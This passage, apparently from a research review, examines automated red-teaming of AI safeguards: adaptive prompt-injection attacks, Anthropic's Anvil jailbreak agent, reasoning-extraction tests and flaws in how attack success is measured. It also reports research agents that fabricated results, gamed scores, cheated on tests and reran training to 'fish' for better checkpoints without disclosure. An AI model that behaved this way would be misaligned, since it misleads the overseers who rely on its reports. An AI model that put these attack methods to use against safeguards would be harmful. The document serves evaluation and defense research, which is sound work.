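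Tailoring the attack to the defense did not always make it stronger either. The attacker trained against the new defense beat it only 3% of the time, while the attacker trained against SecAlign beat the new defense 10% of the time. The first attacker probably did worse because it almost never succeeded during training and so had little to learn from. A strong defense can stall the search for attacks against it, so testers should also try attacks developed against easier targets.

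Automated attacks can reveal weaknesses without access to a model's internals. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model repeatedly revise injections, with only each injection's success rate as feedback. This search is simpler than Claudini's, because the model revises the attack text rather than the algorithm that produces it. On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, five of the ten defenses they tested had stopped nearly all of a benchmark's fixed attacks. The revised injections got through four of the five, including PIGuard, a filter whose failure rate rose from zero to 28%. The fifth, Progent, which limits the tools the agent may use, held up. So a defense can withstand revised attacks, and testing with them can separate defenses that look equally good on fixed tests.

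How much a defense's passing an adaptive test shows depends on the attacker. *APEX* (2026), which proposes another defense for agents, tried AutoDojo with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and found it little better than the original fixed attacks. The researchers left that test out of their adaptive results because it put little extra pressure on the defense. They were right not to count it as evidence of robustness, but a less careful team could have reported that its defense survived an adaptive attack.

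An agent's search can do slightly worse than replaying old attacks. On one of the three benchmarks that Mao and colleagues used, published attacks succeeded 48.6% of the time against Claude Code, while attacks based on the agent's discoveries succeeded 47.6% of the time. The results against Codex were similarly close. Autoresearch should therefore supplement fixed tests rather than replace them.

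The proposal is most useful for deciding which claims to reject, since a break is easier to prove than robustness. The evidence from a defense's survival depends on the agent, the number of rounds, the computing budget and whether the agent used those resources for real attacks. Claude spent about half of one run gaming its score, and those rounds would not have tested a defense. Designers who test their own defenses also have an incentive to stop early, since a weak search for attacks makes the defense look stronger.

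## Do agents find weaknesses in deployed safeguards that human testers miss?

Agents have found weaknesses that human testers missed, at least in tests run by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Its automated attacker, Anvil, found more severe jailbreaks than human testers in nearly every comparison, and found them much faster. But the human testers used more kinds of strategies, and Anthropic built the attacker, the safeguards and the test.

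The result reverses the pattern from 2025, when papers by Javier Rando and colleagues and by Nasr and colleagues reported that people still did better than automated attacks. Rando is now a researcher at Anthropic and helped announce Anvil in November 2026.

### How Anvil works

Anvil attacks classifiers, which are models that check conversations and block the dangerous ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a January 2026 version that combines separate classifier models with probes. It refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

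Anthropic has hours or days to test its safeguards before a release, while attackers have weeks or months afterward. As the classifiers improved, human testers had more trouble finding serious flaws before a release, according to 智东西's *Anthropic新AI红客来了！只用人类1/235的请求量，就找到严重漏洞* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anvil.

Anvil runs many independent Claude sessions in parallel. Each session sends a request to the target, reads the reply and decides what to try next, often over many turns. Researchers can suggest strategies at the start. Unlike the algorithms that agents wrote in Claudini, these attacks are ordinary conversations and do not need access to the target's internals.

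Anvil also has tools for probing the classifier's scores, which Anthropic's best earlier automated system lacked. With similar budgets, Anvil completed 118 of 124 cyberattack tasks and the earlier system completed 75. The new tools may not explain the whole gain, because Anvil also does better when it runs on a stronger Claude model. The comparison also doesn't measure how much Anvil gains by adapting to replies. Measuring that would require a test without feedback, like the one Kramár and colleagues ran.

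### The contest with bounty hunters

Anthropic pays outside testers for jailbreaks through a bug bounty program. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company set a goal in February 2026 of matching the program's hundreds of participants combined at finding jailbreaks related to chemical and biological weapons. It declared the goal met in October, almost three months early.

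Anvil tried the same eight questions as the bounty hunters against each of three generations of classifiers, making 24 pairings of a question with a classifier. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* reports that Anvil beat the best human submission in 23 pairings and tied in the other. Anvil needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

The 23 wins are weaker evidence than they seem, because human testers had sometimes found little for the agents to beat. In one bounty, testers spent 430 hours over more than seven weeks and found a high-severity jailbreak for one of the eight questions and weaker ones for three others. Any working jailbreak would have won on the remaining four. The pairings also overlap, since a strategy that beats one generation of classifiers may beat the next. But a jailbreak on a question where people found nothing is the most useful result for a defender,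 because it reveals a weakness that human testing missed.

Anvil's jailbreaks were also more severe on average when both sides had sent the same number of requests, so sending more requests does not fully explain its advantage.

The per-question comparison may be unfair to the bounty hunters. Anthropic mainly asks them for universal jailbreaks, which work on many questions with little change, so they have less reason to seek the worst possible answer to a single question. But Anvil also did better when Anthropic compared three of its universal jailbreaks with the two best from the latest bounty. Anvil's were more severe both on average and in the worst case, although five jailbreaks are a small sample.

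Earlier human testing had looked more reassuring. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks on the January 2026 classifiers, no single attack got answers to all eight target questions that were as detailed as an undefended model's. Anvil's results do not contradict this, because Anvil could use a different jailbreak for each question and Anthropic has since changed the classifiers. But a system can pass the earlier test and still give dangerous answers to seven of the eight questions.

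### Who judged the severity

The biology results depend on severity grades, and Anthropic was responsible for the grading. Under its own goal, Anthropic was to judge whether Anvil's findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from the bounties, and it judged that they were. The roadmap does not say whether people or a model graded the jailbreaks, or whether the graders knew which ones came from Anvil. There is also no agreed outside standard for severity to check the grades against, as Anthropic notes in a proposal for classifying jailbreaks.

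Grading could unintentionally favor Anvil. If Anvil saw the grader's scores while refining its attacks, it could have learned which answers that grader scores highly, which the bounty hunters could not have done. Outside biologists could test for this by grading both sides' answers without knowing which side wrote each.

### Strategies that only people found

Anthropic also compared how the humans and Anvil attacked. It sampled attack records from both and used Claude to describe the strategies and sort them into 54 kinds.

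| Found by | Kinds of strategy | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 30 | Anvil's average was higher for 21 of the 30 |
| People only | 18 | Median 0.38 |
| Anvil only | 6 | Median 0.65 |

People used 48 of the 54 known kinds and Anvil used 36. A company that replaced its human testers with Anvil would have missed a third of the kinds, compared with a ninth if it had relied only on people.

The 18 strategies that only people found scored lower, perhaps because they are weak or because people carried them out less well. Anvil got better results than people did from most of the strategies that both found, so some of the 18 might become more dangerous if Anvil tried them. Researchers could test this by giving Anvil those strategies as starting points. Human testers would then be useful even if they rarely produced the most severe jailbreak themselves.

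The counts are rough because a strategy missing from a sample may appear elsewhere in the records, and Claude could have divided the same attacks into 20 kinds or 100. Researchers can also give Anvil starting strategies, so some of the 30 shared kinds may have come from people. The comparison shows which strategies Anvil could use, but not how many it would have thought of on its own.

### Eleven successes or two?

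The cybersecurity tests depend less on judgments of severity. The target model has to carry out an attack in a simulated environment without triggering the classifiers, and a program can often check the result. In the benchmark ExploitGym, for example, the model has to exploit an old flaw in open-source software and read a protected marker.

In a test by Anthropic, the rule for counting successes reduced outside experts' success rate from 50% to 9%. Anthropic asked the experts to attack four model setups on six tasks, which gives 24 combinations. They tried 22 and reported success in 11. When Anthropic checked the records, it found that in nine of the 11 the experts had used a second model, with weaker safeguards or none, to write or run attack code. Anthropic excluded those nine because its definition requires the protected model to complete every step itself.

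Anthropic's strict rule measures whether the safeguards stop the protected model from carrying out a whole attack. The experts' count is closer to what a real attacker cares about, because an attacker can combine several models. But it can also attribute the helper's work to the protected model. Testers could check for this by giving the helper the same tasks alone. If the helper completed them, the protected model added little, and if it failed, the protected model had provided something the attacker needed.

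Anvil succeeded in all 24 combinations under the strict rule, taking between half an hour and three and a half hours to find its first success in each. It therefore did better than the experts however their successes are counted, but the size of the gap depends on the rule. If the experts did not know about the strict rule beforehand, they had no reason to avoid a helper, and the two successes that count under that rule would understate what they could have done.

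In a cybersecurity test of the models Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, two outside teams spent more than 225 hours and sent over 42,000 requests without finding a universal jailbreak. Reporting only this result would have made the safeguards look unbroken, because it would have left out jailbreaks that worked on single tasks.

Anthropic also ran Anvil with the target's safeguards turned off to measure how much they slow an attacker down. Most tasks took 100 to 1,000 messages without safeguards and 1,000 to 10,000 with them, and the largest increase was 28-fold. On ExploitBench, the hardest of the benchmarks, Anvil needed an average of about 2,800 messages per task to get the protected Opus 5 to succeed. Anvil still completed the great majority of the tasks with the safeguards on.

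### Measuring a safeguard by the cost of beating it

When an attacker nearly always succeeds eventually, the attack success rate cannot show whether a safeguard has improved. Suppose an attacker beats both an old and a new classifier on every task, but needs 1,000 requests for the old one and 3,000 for the new one. The attack success rate is 100% for both, even though the new classifier takes three times as many requests to beat.

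Anthropic used this kind of measure for classifiers meant to stop attackers from extracting its models' hidden reasoning, which the models write out but users are not supposed to see. Anthropic gave Anvil tasks in mathematics, science and programming, scored each leak by how complete it was, and counted leaks that scored above a set threshold as substantial. It then measured how many requests Anvil needed before half of the test sessions had produced a substantial leak.

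The halfway point is a sensible choice because an average over all the sessions would be undefined if even one never succeeded, and the first success could be luck. But it gives little information about the easiest cases, and a real attacker may need only one of those.

Running the full search took about a day. To save time, Anthropic built a library of 79 sessions, each pairing a task with a strategy that had worked before. With the library, an evaluation takes three hours and still ranks the classifier versions in the same order. The risk is that designers could tune a classifier to stop the strategies in the library and leave it open to new ones, so they would still need to run the full search occasionally.

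The number of requests an attack needs also depends on the attacker. Anvil is more effective with a stronger Claude model, so an upgrade to Anvil might make an unchanged classifier seem worse. Researchers can compare two classifiers by request count only if they use the same attacking model, tools and success threshold.

Request counts are an even less reliable way to compare Anvil with people. Anvil found its first substantial leak after 435 requests, while human experts needed about 102,200, or 235 times as many. But the experts sent those requests in a little over 27 hours, roughly one per second, so they were almost certainly using scripts and had little reason to save requests. The ratio therefore shows that Anvil used its requests more carefully, but it doesn't show that Anvil was 235 times faster or cheaper.

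The gap is probably not due to luck, even though it compares only one first success on each side. If every request had the same small chance of success for both Anvil and the experts, a gap at least this large in Anvil's favor would have a probability of about 1/(1 + 235), or 0.4%. This is only a rough guide because real requests are not independent, but later results support the same conclusion. The experts had their first substantial leak at 102,200 requests, and by the same number of requests Anvil had succeeded on at least 38 of its 76 target tasks.

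In this test, Anvil found serious leaks on more tasks than the experts did and with fewer requests, about 132,000 in total compared with their 2.04 million or so. The worst leaks Anvil found were about as severe as the worst the experts found.

### Fixed attacks, adaptive attacks and real traffic

Anthropic checked the improved classifiers by replaying a fixed set of attacks, letting Anvil adapt its attacks to the new versions, and measuring how often attempts to extract hidden reasoning succeeded in real traffic.

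| Test | Model | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed attacks that got through | Not specified | 31.5% | 0.4% |
| Requests Anvil needed for half the sessions to succeed | Opus 5.5 | 2,631 | 9,003 |
| Requests Anvil needed for half the sessions to succeed | Fable 5.1 | 1,254 | 3,764 |
| Successful extraction in real traffic | Opus 5 | 18.6% | 8.1% |
| Successful extraction in real traffic | Fable 5.1 | 33.8% | 0% |

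All three tests showed an improvement, but its size varied. The fixed attacks became almost 80 times less likely to get through. Anvil could still beat the new classifiers with three to three and a half times as many requests, so the fixed attacks alone would have made Anthropic look closer to solving the problem than it was. In real traffic, the success rate fell to zero for Fable 5.1 but only by a little over half for Opus 5.

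The fixed test therefore showed that Anthropic had closed known holes, but it was a misleading estimate of what an adaptive attacker could do. Nasr and colleagues found the same problem in the evaluations of published defenses.

Real traffic is a valuable check because neither Anvil nor Anthropic chose the attacks. However, Anthropic can count only the extraction attempts it recognizes, and attackers may give up on a model or change their methods after an update. Anthropic also made other improvements to its protections during the same period, so it does not attribute the whole drop to Anvil. The figures support using Anvil to tell whether a new classifier is better than an old one, but they are too few to predict how much a given rise in Anvil's costs will reduce successful attacks by real users.

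### Unequal conditions and outside evidence

Access may explain part of Anvil's lead. Anvil can probe the classifier's scores, so it can tell when a blocked request came close to getting through. A tester who sees only that a request was blocked learns much less from each failure. Human testers also benefit from better access. Anthropic gave government testers prototypes of its safeguards and versions of its models with different levels of protection, including none, and concluded that this access led to more sophisticated discoveries.

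A fair contest between Claude and human experts would give both sides the same tools, information and goals. Anthropic instead wanted to find out whether its internal system could do better than its bounty program, and for that purpose the extra access is a legitimate advantage. But this access makes Anvil a poor model of an outside attacker, who might never find the same jailbreak without the scores. Once someone has found a jailbreak, though, others may be able to use it without the scores.

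The times are not directly comparable either. Anvil's 24 to 48 hours are elapsed time, with many sessions running at once, whereas the bounty's 430 hours are working hours. To learn which method is better value, a company would have to compare Anvil's computing costs with the testers' pay.

Outsiders would have trouble repeating the test, partly because Claude's safeguards block most of Anvil's sessions when they are turned on for the attacking model. Independent evidence on deployed products is less favorable to agents. On one benchmark in the study by Mao and colleagues, attacks based on an agent's discoveries did no better against Claude Code than published attacks. This does not refute Anthropic's result, because the study tested a different product and did not compare the agent with human testers on the same targets. But it suggests that an agent's lead over people in one company's tests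 may not carry over to other systems.

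## Do the experiments agents build test what they are meant to test?

Agents have often built experiments that did not test what they were meant to test. In 2025, agents doing general machine learning research repeatedly reported results from experiments that had never run, or that left out the method under test. Current agents write much better code, but in a 2026 physics study, some of them explained correct results with reasons that their own data contradicted. None of these studies involved attacks on safety defenses. Research on attacks shows how far particular faults can distort an attack success rate, but people designed most of those experiments.

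### How a broken experiment produces a believable number

If one step of an attack experiment fails quietly, the others still run and the experiment still produces a percentage.

| Fault | Measured attack success |
|---|---|
| The defense never runs | Too high |
| The prompt format differs from deployment | Too high or too low |
| Errors count as inputs the defense allowed | Too high |
| Errors count as blocked attacks | Too low |
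| A length limit cuts replies short | Usually too low |
| The judge accepts harmless or useless replies | Too high |
| The judge misses harmful replies | Too low |

A defense in an agent's experiment can have no effect because the code ignores a setting or a filter checks the wrong piece of text. The experiment then measures the undefended model, and the agent reports that its attack beat the defense. Rerunning the agent's code would give the same wrong answer, so a replay of the attack has to use a separately installed copy of the defense.

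An experiment can also test the wrong model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes a test of general abilities in which Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks and switched to Opus 4.8 partway through. The switch appeared in a separate log, not in the reply. A jailbreak experiment based only on replies would attribute Opus 4.8's behavior to Fable 5, making Fable 5 seem easier or harder to break than it is, depending on which model is more vulnerable.

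The prompt format matters because Chouldechova and colleagues count the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the sampling settings and the length limit as part of the target. An experiment that changes any of them tests a different system. Leaving out a system prompt that tells the model to refuse would make attacks look stronger than they are. A garbled format could make the model write nonsense, which would make attacks look weaker than they are.

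Some defenses against prompt injection are especially sensitive to format. The defense by Shilov and colleagues, for example, labels each token as trusted or untrusted. If an agent's code pasted a web page into the user's instructions, the defense would treat the planted text as trusted, and the attack would look stronger than it is.

### A filter that crashes

Suppose 80% of attacks succeed against a model without a filter, and 5% succeed when the filter works. During the experiment, the filter crashes on a random quarter of the inputs. If the code lets those inputs through to the model, the measured rate is

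0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 80% = 23.75%.

If the code counts every crash as a blocked attack, the measured rate is

0.75 × 5% + 0.25 × 0% = 3.75%.

Depending on one line of error handling, the measured rate is therefore either nearly five times the true rate or a quarter below it. The underestimate is the smaller error but is easier to miss, because the defense's designer hoped for a low number.

The correct rate depends on why the filter crashed. If the deployed filter crashes in the same way and lets the inputs through, 23.75% is correct and the crash is a real weakness. If only the test code crashes, the correct rate is 5%. Dropping the crashed inputs would also give 5%, but only because these crashes are random. If the filter crashed mostly on long inputs, and the strongest attacks were long, dropping the crashed inputs would hide those attacks.

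Empty replies raise a similar problem. Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, ran automated attacks on three Anthropic models and counted every empty reply as a failed attack. Across the two methods that all three models faced, Opus 4.8 answered 91% of attempts, Fable 5.1 answered 76% and Fable 5 only 56%. One method was a search in which an attacking model kept rewording its most promising prompts, with these results:

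| Model | Success rate, all attempts | Success rate, answered attempts only |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8.5% | 10.1% |
| Fable 5 | 5.0% | 9.7% |
| Fable 5.1 | 8.8% | 12.1% |

Fable 5 looks much safer than Opus 4.8 in the first column and about the same in the second. The first column measures how often attacks succeed, counting empty replies as failures because an attacker gets nothing from them. The second measures how well a model resists when it does answer. But if some empty replies came from a connection fault, the first column would wrongly count those attacks as blocked by the model. With the other method, a single persuasive rewording, success rates were far apart even among answered attempts, at 3.1% for Opus 4.8, 0.7% for Fable 5 and 9.5% for Fable 5.1.

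Cutting a reply short can hide a successful attack. Franco read a random sample of Fable 5.1 replies that five judge models had all rated harmful. About a fifth opened with a refusal or an educational framing and then supplied the requested content. A judge that saw only the opening would have recorded those attacks as failures. Some judges make the opposite mistake and reward a reply that begins by agreeing, even if it never delivers anything harmful.

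### How often judges are wrong

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) tested four judges on 596 replies that people had already labeled. One judge was a classifier from the HarmBench benchmark, trained to detect harmful replies. The other three were small general chat models instructed to grade the replies. The table gives the error rates implied by Gao's results and the attack success rate each judge would have reported for the same replies.

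| Judge | Harmless replies flagged | Harmful replies missed | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 16% | 3% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 13% | 35% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 83% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1% | 94% | 3% |
| Majority of human labelers | n/a | n/a | 45% |

Changing only the judge moves the result from 3% to 53%. Larger chat models would probably do better, and these ones might too with better instructions, since Gao did not tune the instructions. The classifier may have had an advantage, because HarmBench's creators assembled these replies to validate it. It was 90% accurate on them, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* found the same classifier much less accurate on harder replies. Its accuracy was 45% on replies from a Llama model and 58% on replies from a Gemma model, where guessing would give 50%. Those replies were to undisguised requests, and equal numbers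 were harmful and harmless.

False alarms do the most damage when a defense works well, because nearly all the replies are then harmless. Suppose the HarmBench classifier made the same errors on the filter from the earlier example, which really lets 5% of attacks succeed. The reported rate would be

0.974 × 5% + 0.16 × 95% ≈ 20%,

and about three-quarters of the reported successes would be harmless replies.

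Gao suggests correcting for false alarms by multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are really harmful. This works only if researchers measure precision on replies from the defense they are testing, and Gao does recommend having people label a sample of the same data. Precision depends on how often attacks succeed. The classifier's precision was 83.5% on Gao's replies, nearly half of which were harmful, but it would be only about 24% for the filter. Multiplying the filter's reported rate of 20% by 83.5% gives 17%, still more than three times the true rate.

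The same judge can overstate an attack's success rate in one experiment and understate it in another. *ATTCK-R* (2026), which proposes a jailbreak that unfolds over a long conversation, compared its judge with human ratings. The judge wrongly flagged 15 of 157 harmless conversations as harmful (9.6%) and missed 18 of 122 harmful ones (14.8%). With those error rates, it would overstate true success rates below about 39% and understate higher ones. The attack's reported success rate was 70.6%, so the true rate was probably about 80%. The paper's correction gives 70% because of an arithmetic mistake.

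Judge errors can also change which attack looks best. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that initially ranked first tries many slightly altered copies of a request and keeps the reply that looks most harmful. It ranked last after the researchers corrected for the judge's precision, because each extra try had been another chance for the judge to mislabel a harmless reply as harmful.

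Adding judges helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judges, from five different companies, agreed. The panel rejected 6% of the successes flagged by the first scorer in one set of attacks and 85% in another, so no single correction to the first scorer's results would have worked for both. An earlier version of the study, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), required a majority of three judges. One of them confirmed 99–100% of the cases it judged, so in practice an attack needed only one more vote. That version reported a success rate of about 11% for the strongest attack on Opus 4.8, compared with 8.5% in the revision.

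A panel cannot catch harmful replies that the first scorer missed, because it never receives them. Its members may also make the same mistakes as one another. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that on some kinds of requests, almost all the judges agreed with one another but consistently disagreed with people.

An agent that uses the judge's verdicts to improve an attack may learn to get replies that the judge wrongly labels harmful instead of truly harmful ones. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found signs of this in standard automated attacks, where human raters did not find the replies clearly more harmful as the attacks progressed.

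### Experiments that never ran

*MLR-Bench* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 201 tasks in general machine learning research, reported that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of cases. That figure comes from ten of the tasks, on which Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carried out the experiments. In eight of the ten, the results came from made-up or placeholder data. With so few tasks, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97%.

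The problem often started when code failed to run. The agent generated simulated results and continued instead of reporting the failure, even when instructed not to fabricate anything.

Chen and colleagues also examined papers that two research agents wrote on the same ten tasks. Two language models looked for specific kinds of error, and people checked what they found. These errors included "faked experimental results", where the agent invented the data or never performed the experiment, and "hallucinated methodology", where the paper described a technique the code did not contain. Both appeared in more than half of each agent's papers. In attack research, a paper with hallucinated methodology could report on a defense that the code never applied.

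Human reviewers mostly read the papers and caught numbers that made no sense, such as a score of 0.65 for random guessing when it should have been about 0.5. The language models also read the code and logs and found more fabrication. Invented attack success rates might be even harder to catch, since 4% and 24% are both believable. Outsiders also often lack the records they need to check results. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 24 automated research systems and found that 83% released code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution logs needed to reproduce a run.

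An experiment can run without errors and still not test the idea it was meant to test. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) had the AI Scientist, Sakana AI's automated research system, study ways to reduce the energy use of recommendation algorithms, using GPT-4o and a single dataset. Five of its twelve experiments failed because of coding errors.

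One of the seven experiments that ran was supposed to compare four values of a setting, from 2 to 5, but the code left the setting at 2 throughout. The AI Scientist also failed to rerun the standard method for comparison. It then reported that the new method performed better, which was impossible because the method was designed only to save computation. The system's built-in reviewer recommended rejecting all seven resulting papers, but it missed the most serious flaws.

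The equivalent in attack research would be an agent that claims to test a defense against attacks of four strengths but runs the weakest one every time. The code would finish without errors, and the defense would look robust.

These failure rates are out of date. Newer agents run fully specified experiments more reliably, as Eniolade's test showed, so they should have fewer crashes to cover up. But an agent that programs better will not necessarily admit its failures or notice when working code tests the wrong thing.

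### Right result, wrong explanation

Eulig (2026) found in *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* that a newer agent can run an experiment correctly and still misunderstand it. In this physics study, agents used the arrival times of light in a simulated ice detector to look for a difference between muons and electrons. In 4 of 20 runs with Claude Opus 4.6 and 3 of 8 with two Gemini 2.5 models, the agent's result held up on its own data, but its explanation either contradicted that data or claimed more than the agent had tested.

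Three of the Claude runs made the same mistake of measuring how much light arrived in the first 20–25% of each event's own duration, instead of in a fixed window. At 10 meters, the average was 92% for electrons and 69% for muons, and the agents concluded that electrons produce a sharper initial burst. But over a fixed window of one nanosecond, the figures were 17% for electrons and 37% for muons, so muons had the sharper burst.

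The agents' measure actually tracked the amount of light. Electron events produced about eight times as many detected photons, and a few late photons stretched the event's duration, so most of the others fell into the "early" part. At 25 meters, where both particles produced similar amounts of light, the difference disappeared. None of the three agents tried the fixed window, which would have exposed the mistake.

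An agent that caught one error could still miss another. Eulig gave five Claude runs a partly false hint, and all five rejected the false part because it conflicted with their data. One of them then defended its choice of measure with claims that its own tables contradicted.

When Eulig told the agents which measure to use, they applied it correctly in all five runs and recognized where it became unreliable. They struggled to choose what to measure and to understand why it worked. Eulig studied one simulation and was the only person who classified the runs, so the study shows that this failure happens but not how common it is.

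The same failure in attack research could mislead people about where a defense works. Suppose an agent finds that a filter blocks 95% of attacks and concludes that it works by recognizing harmful intent. If the filter actually blocks long inputs, and all the test attacks were long, the explanation is wrong even though the 95% figure is correct. Anyone who believed the explanation would expect the filter to block short attacks too. Testing a few short attacks would expose the error.

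## Which runs and data do agents leave out?

Agents have left out repeated runs, changes to the data and the earlier work their methods came from. In one 2026 study, two agents repeated nearly the same training run until chance gave them a better score, and disclosed this barely or not at all. But in another, agents dropped attractive claims and reported negative results instead. Both studies covered general AI research, not attacks on safety defenses, but similar omissions could change an attack success rate, and the size of the change is easy to calculate.

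### Cases that disappear

An attack experiment can lose cases even when its code works as the agent intended. The target may take too long to reply, the attacking model may refuse to write the attack, or the code may be unable to parse the judge's verdict. The agent may also filter out prompts it considers invalid. If the code skips these cases and the report gives only a percentage, a reader cannot tell that anything is missing.

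Suppose an agent tries an attack on 200 prompts and records 60 successes, 90 failures and 50 errors. The attack success rate is 30% of all prompts (60/200) or 40% of the completed ones (60/150). Neither has to be the rate the agent would have found without the errors. If none of the 50 missing attacks would have worked, that rate is 30%, and if all of them would have, it is 110/200, or 55%. In general, with s successes and m missing cases among n prompts,

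s/n ≤ rate without errors ≤ (s + m)/n.

As with the crashing filter, dropping the errors gives the right rate only if the errors are random. Increasing the number of prompts to 2,000 would leave the same range of 30% to 55% if the share of errors stayed the same, so the agent has to rerun the missing cases or report the range.

Dropping errors can also change which attack looks stronger. Suppose a second attack runs without errors and succeeds on 70 of the 200 prompts, a rate of 35%. That is higher than the first attack's rate if errors count as failures, but lower if the agent drops them.

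A test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much an exclusion rule can matter. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a human if the model completes it half the time. Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies. According to R&D World, the estimate was about 11 hours when those attempts counted as failures, which is METR's standard rule, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. Discarding those attempts removed the data for several long tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

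### Runs that disappear

An agent can include every case from a run and still mislead readers by reporting only its best run. Suppose an attack has a 30% chance of success on each of 40 prompts. A single run will average 12 successes and reach 17 or more only about 6% of the time. But if the agent makes 20 independent runs, the best will typically have about 17 successes, or 43%, even though a new run would still average 30%.

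Choosing the lowest result instead would make a defense look better than it is, with an attack success rate of about 17%. Larger tests reduce the problem, and with 400 prompts the highest of 20 results would average about 34%. The problem is also smaller if some prompts nearly always work and others nearly always fail, because the runs then vary less.

*A Multi-Agent LLM System for Automated Tuning of Specialized Neural Network Models* (2026) tested for this effect in a physics problem. Agents searched for better ways to set up a neural network, and the researchers then retrained two of the agents' choices ten times each. One choice had an error of 0.00066 in the search, lower than in any of its ten retrainings. That would happen one time in eleven even without selection, so it is only modest evidence of luck. The other choice's error in the search was close to its average when retrained.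 Both choices cut the average error by a factor of more than 100 compared with the starting design, so the improvement was real even if luck exaggerated it.

Reporting the best run is less misleading when the report says so, because readers can allow for it. *InnoGym* (2025), a benchmark of how innovative agents are, states that it gives the best score of three runs and counts only runs with a valid submission. In the example with 40 prompts, the best of three runs would average about 36%. Readers of *InnoGym* still do not learn how often the agents produced nothing valid.

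Whole projects can also go unreported. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have agents produce a machine learning paper. Three failed during implementation or evaluation, and a venue for papers with AI first authors accepted the fourth. If Trehan and Chopra had described only the accepted paper, readers would not have known about the three failures.

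### Selection built into the software

Sometimes the scaffold selects runs or data before the agent writes anything. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two automated research systems, Agent Laboratory and version 2 of Sakana's AI Scientist. To rule out memorized answers, they invented a task in which a program must work out a hidden rule for classifying sequences of colored shapes.

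Both systems run several experiments and use a language model to pick the most promising one. Researchers should make that choice without looking at the test data, since otherwise the test score of the winner is partly luck. To find out what the choice depended on, Luo and colleagues took five candidate experiments from each of 20 projects. The candidates had the same ranking on the training, validation and test data. The team then reversed the test scores, so that the best candidate in training had the worst test score, and left everything else unchanged. Over 200 trials per condition, the systems chose as follows:

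| System | Candidate | Chosen with original test scores | Chosen with reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | Best in training | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory | Worst in training | 1% | 10% |
| AI Scientist v2 | Best in training | 82% | 31.5% |
| AI Scientist v2 | Worst in training | 0% | 49% |

A system that ignored the test scores would have made the same choices in both conditions. Both systems relied on the scores, the AI Scientist heavily. Because the researchers created the conflict between the scores, the experiment does not measure how much the systems' real papers overstate their results. But it does show that an agent could report the selected experiment accurately and still give an inflated number, because the software had already discarded the less lucky ones.

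The choice of benchmark can have a similar effect. Luo and colleagues asked the systems to choose four of 20 datasets, which had random names and ranged from easy to extremely hard. When the AI Scientist saw no earlier results, 18% of its choices were easy datasets. When it saw the best previous score on each, the share rose to 47%. An agent studying attacks could similarly choose the defenses that earlier attacks had beaten most often. Agent Laboratory instead took the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice.

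List order also affected which results Agent Laboratory reported. The researchers gave it two equally valid measures of accuracy. When the measure that gave extra weight to sequences with many shapes came first, all 20 runs reported only that measure, even though it gave the lower score in half of them. A missing result therefore doesn't prove that an agent was trying to look good.

Other omissions did inflate the scores. In another test, Luo and colleagues mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so no valid method should score much above 80% or 70%, respectively. In five of its 20 runs, the AI Scientist used only part of the data or made up new data, and in three of those it reported 100% accuracy. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two of 20 runs and did not disclose it in either paper. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system had trained on the test data.

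These omissions are hard to detect from the finished paper alone. A language model checking for after-the-fact selection caught 32% of cases when it had only the paper and 67% when it also had the code and logs. Its false alarm rate was similar in both cases, at 25% and 27%.

### Agents that fished for a better score

The two systems in that study date from 2025, but newer agents have also inflated their results through selection. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether an agent can discover a machine learning technique as good as one from a recent paper that the model has never seen. That recent paper introduced SDPO, a way of training a language model on its own earlier mistakes.

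Epoch AI gave Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of graphics processor time each and told them to develop a new training technique that beat a strong existing one. The agents had no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, write the code, run the experiments and analyze the results.

When they struggled to make progress, both agents reran nearly identical training runs, which gave a useless method more chances to get a good score. In the transcripts, both recognized that this would falsely inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the measures, and Sol's did not mention its reruns.

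Owen and Bye say this is probably reward hacking but leave open whether the agents were cheating intentionally, confused or behaving incoherently. The transcripts show that the agents knew how repeated runs affect a score, so ignorance does not explain the behavior.

When the researchers checked the work, they found that Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. On a generous reading, Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gains, but it also made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when the researchers compared methods after similar training times and counted only the part of Sol's method that the task allowed. Because this correction also accounts for the slower training, the drop does not show how much the reruns alone contributed.

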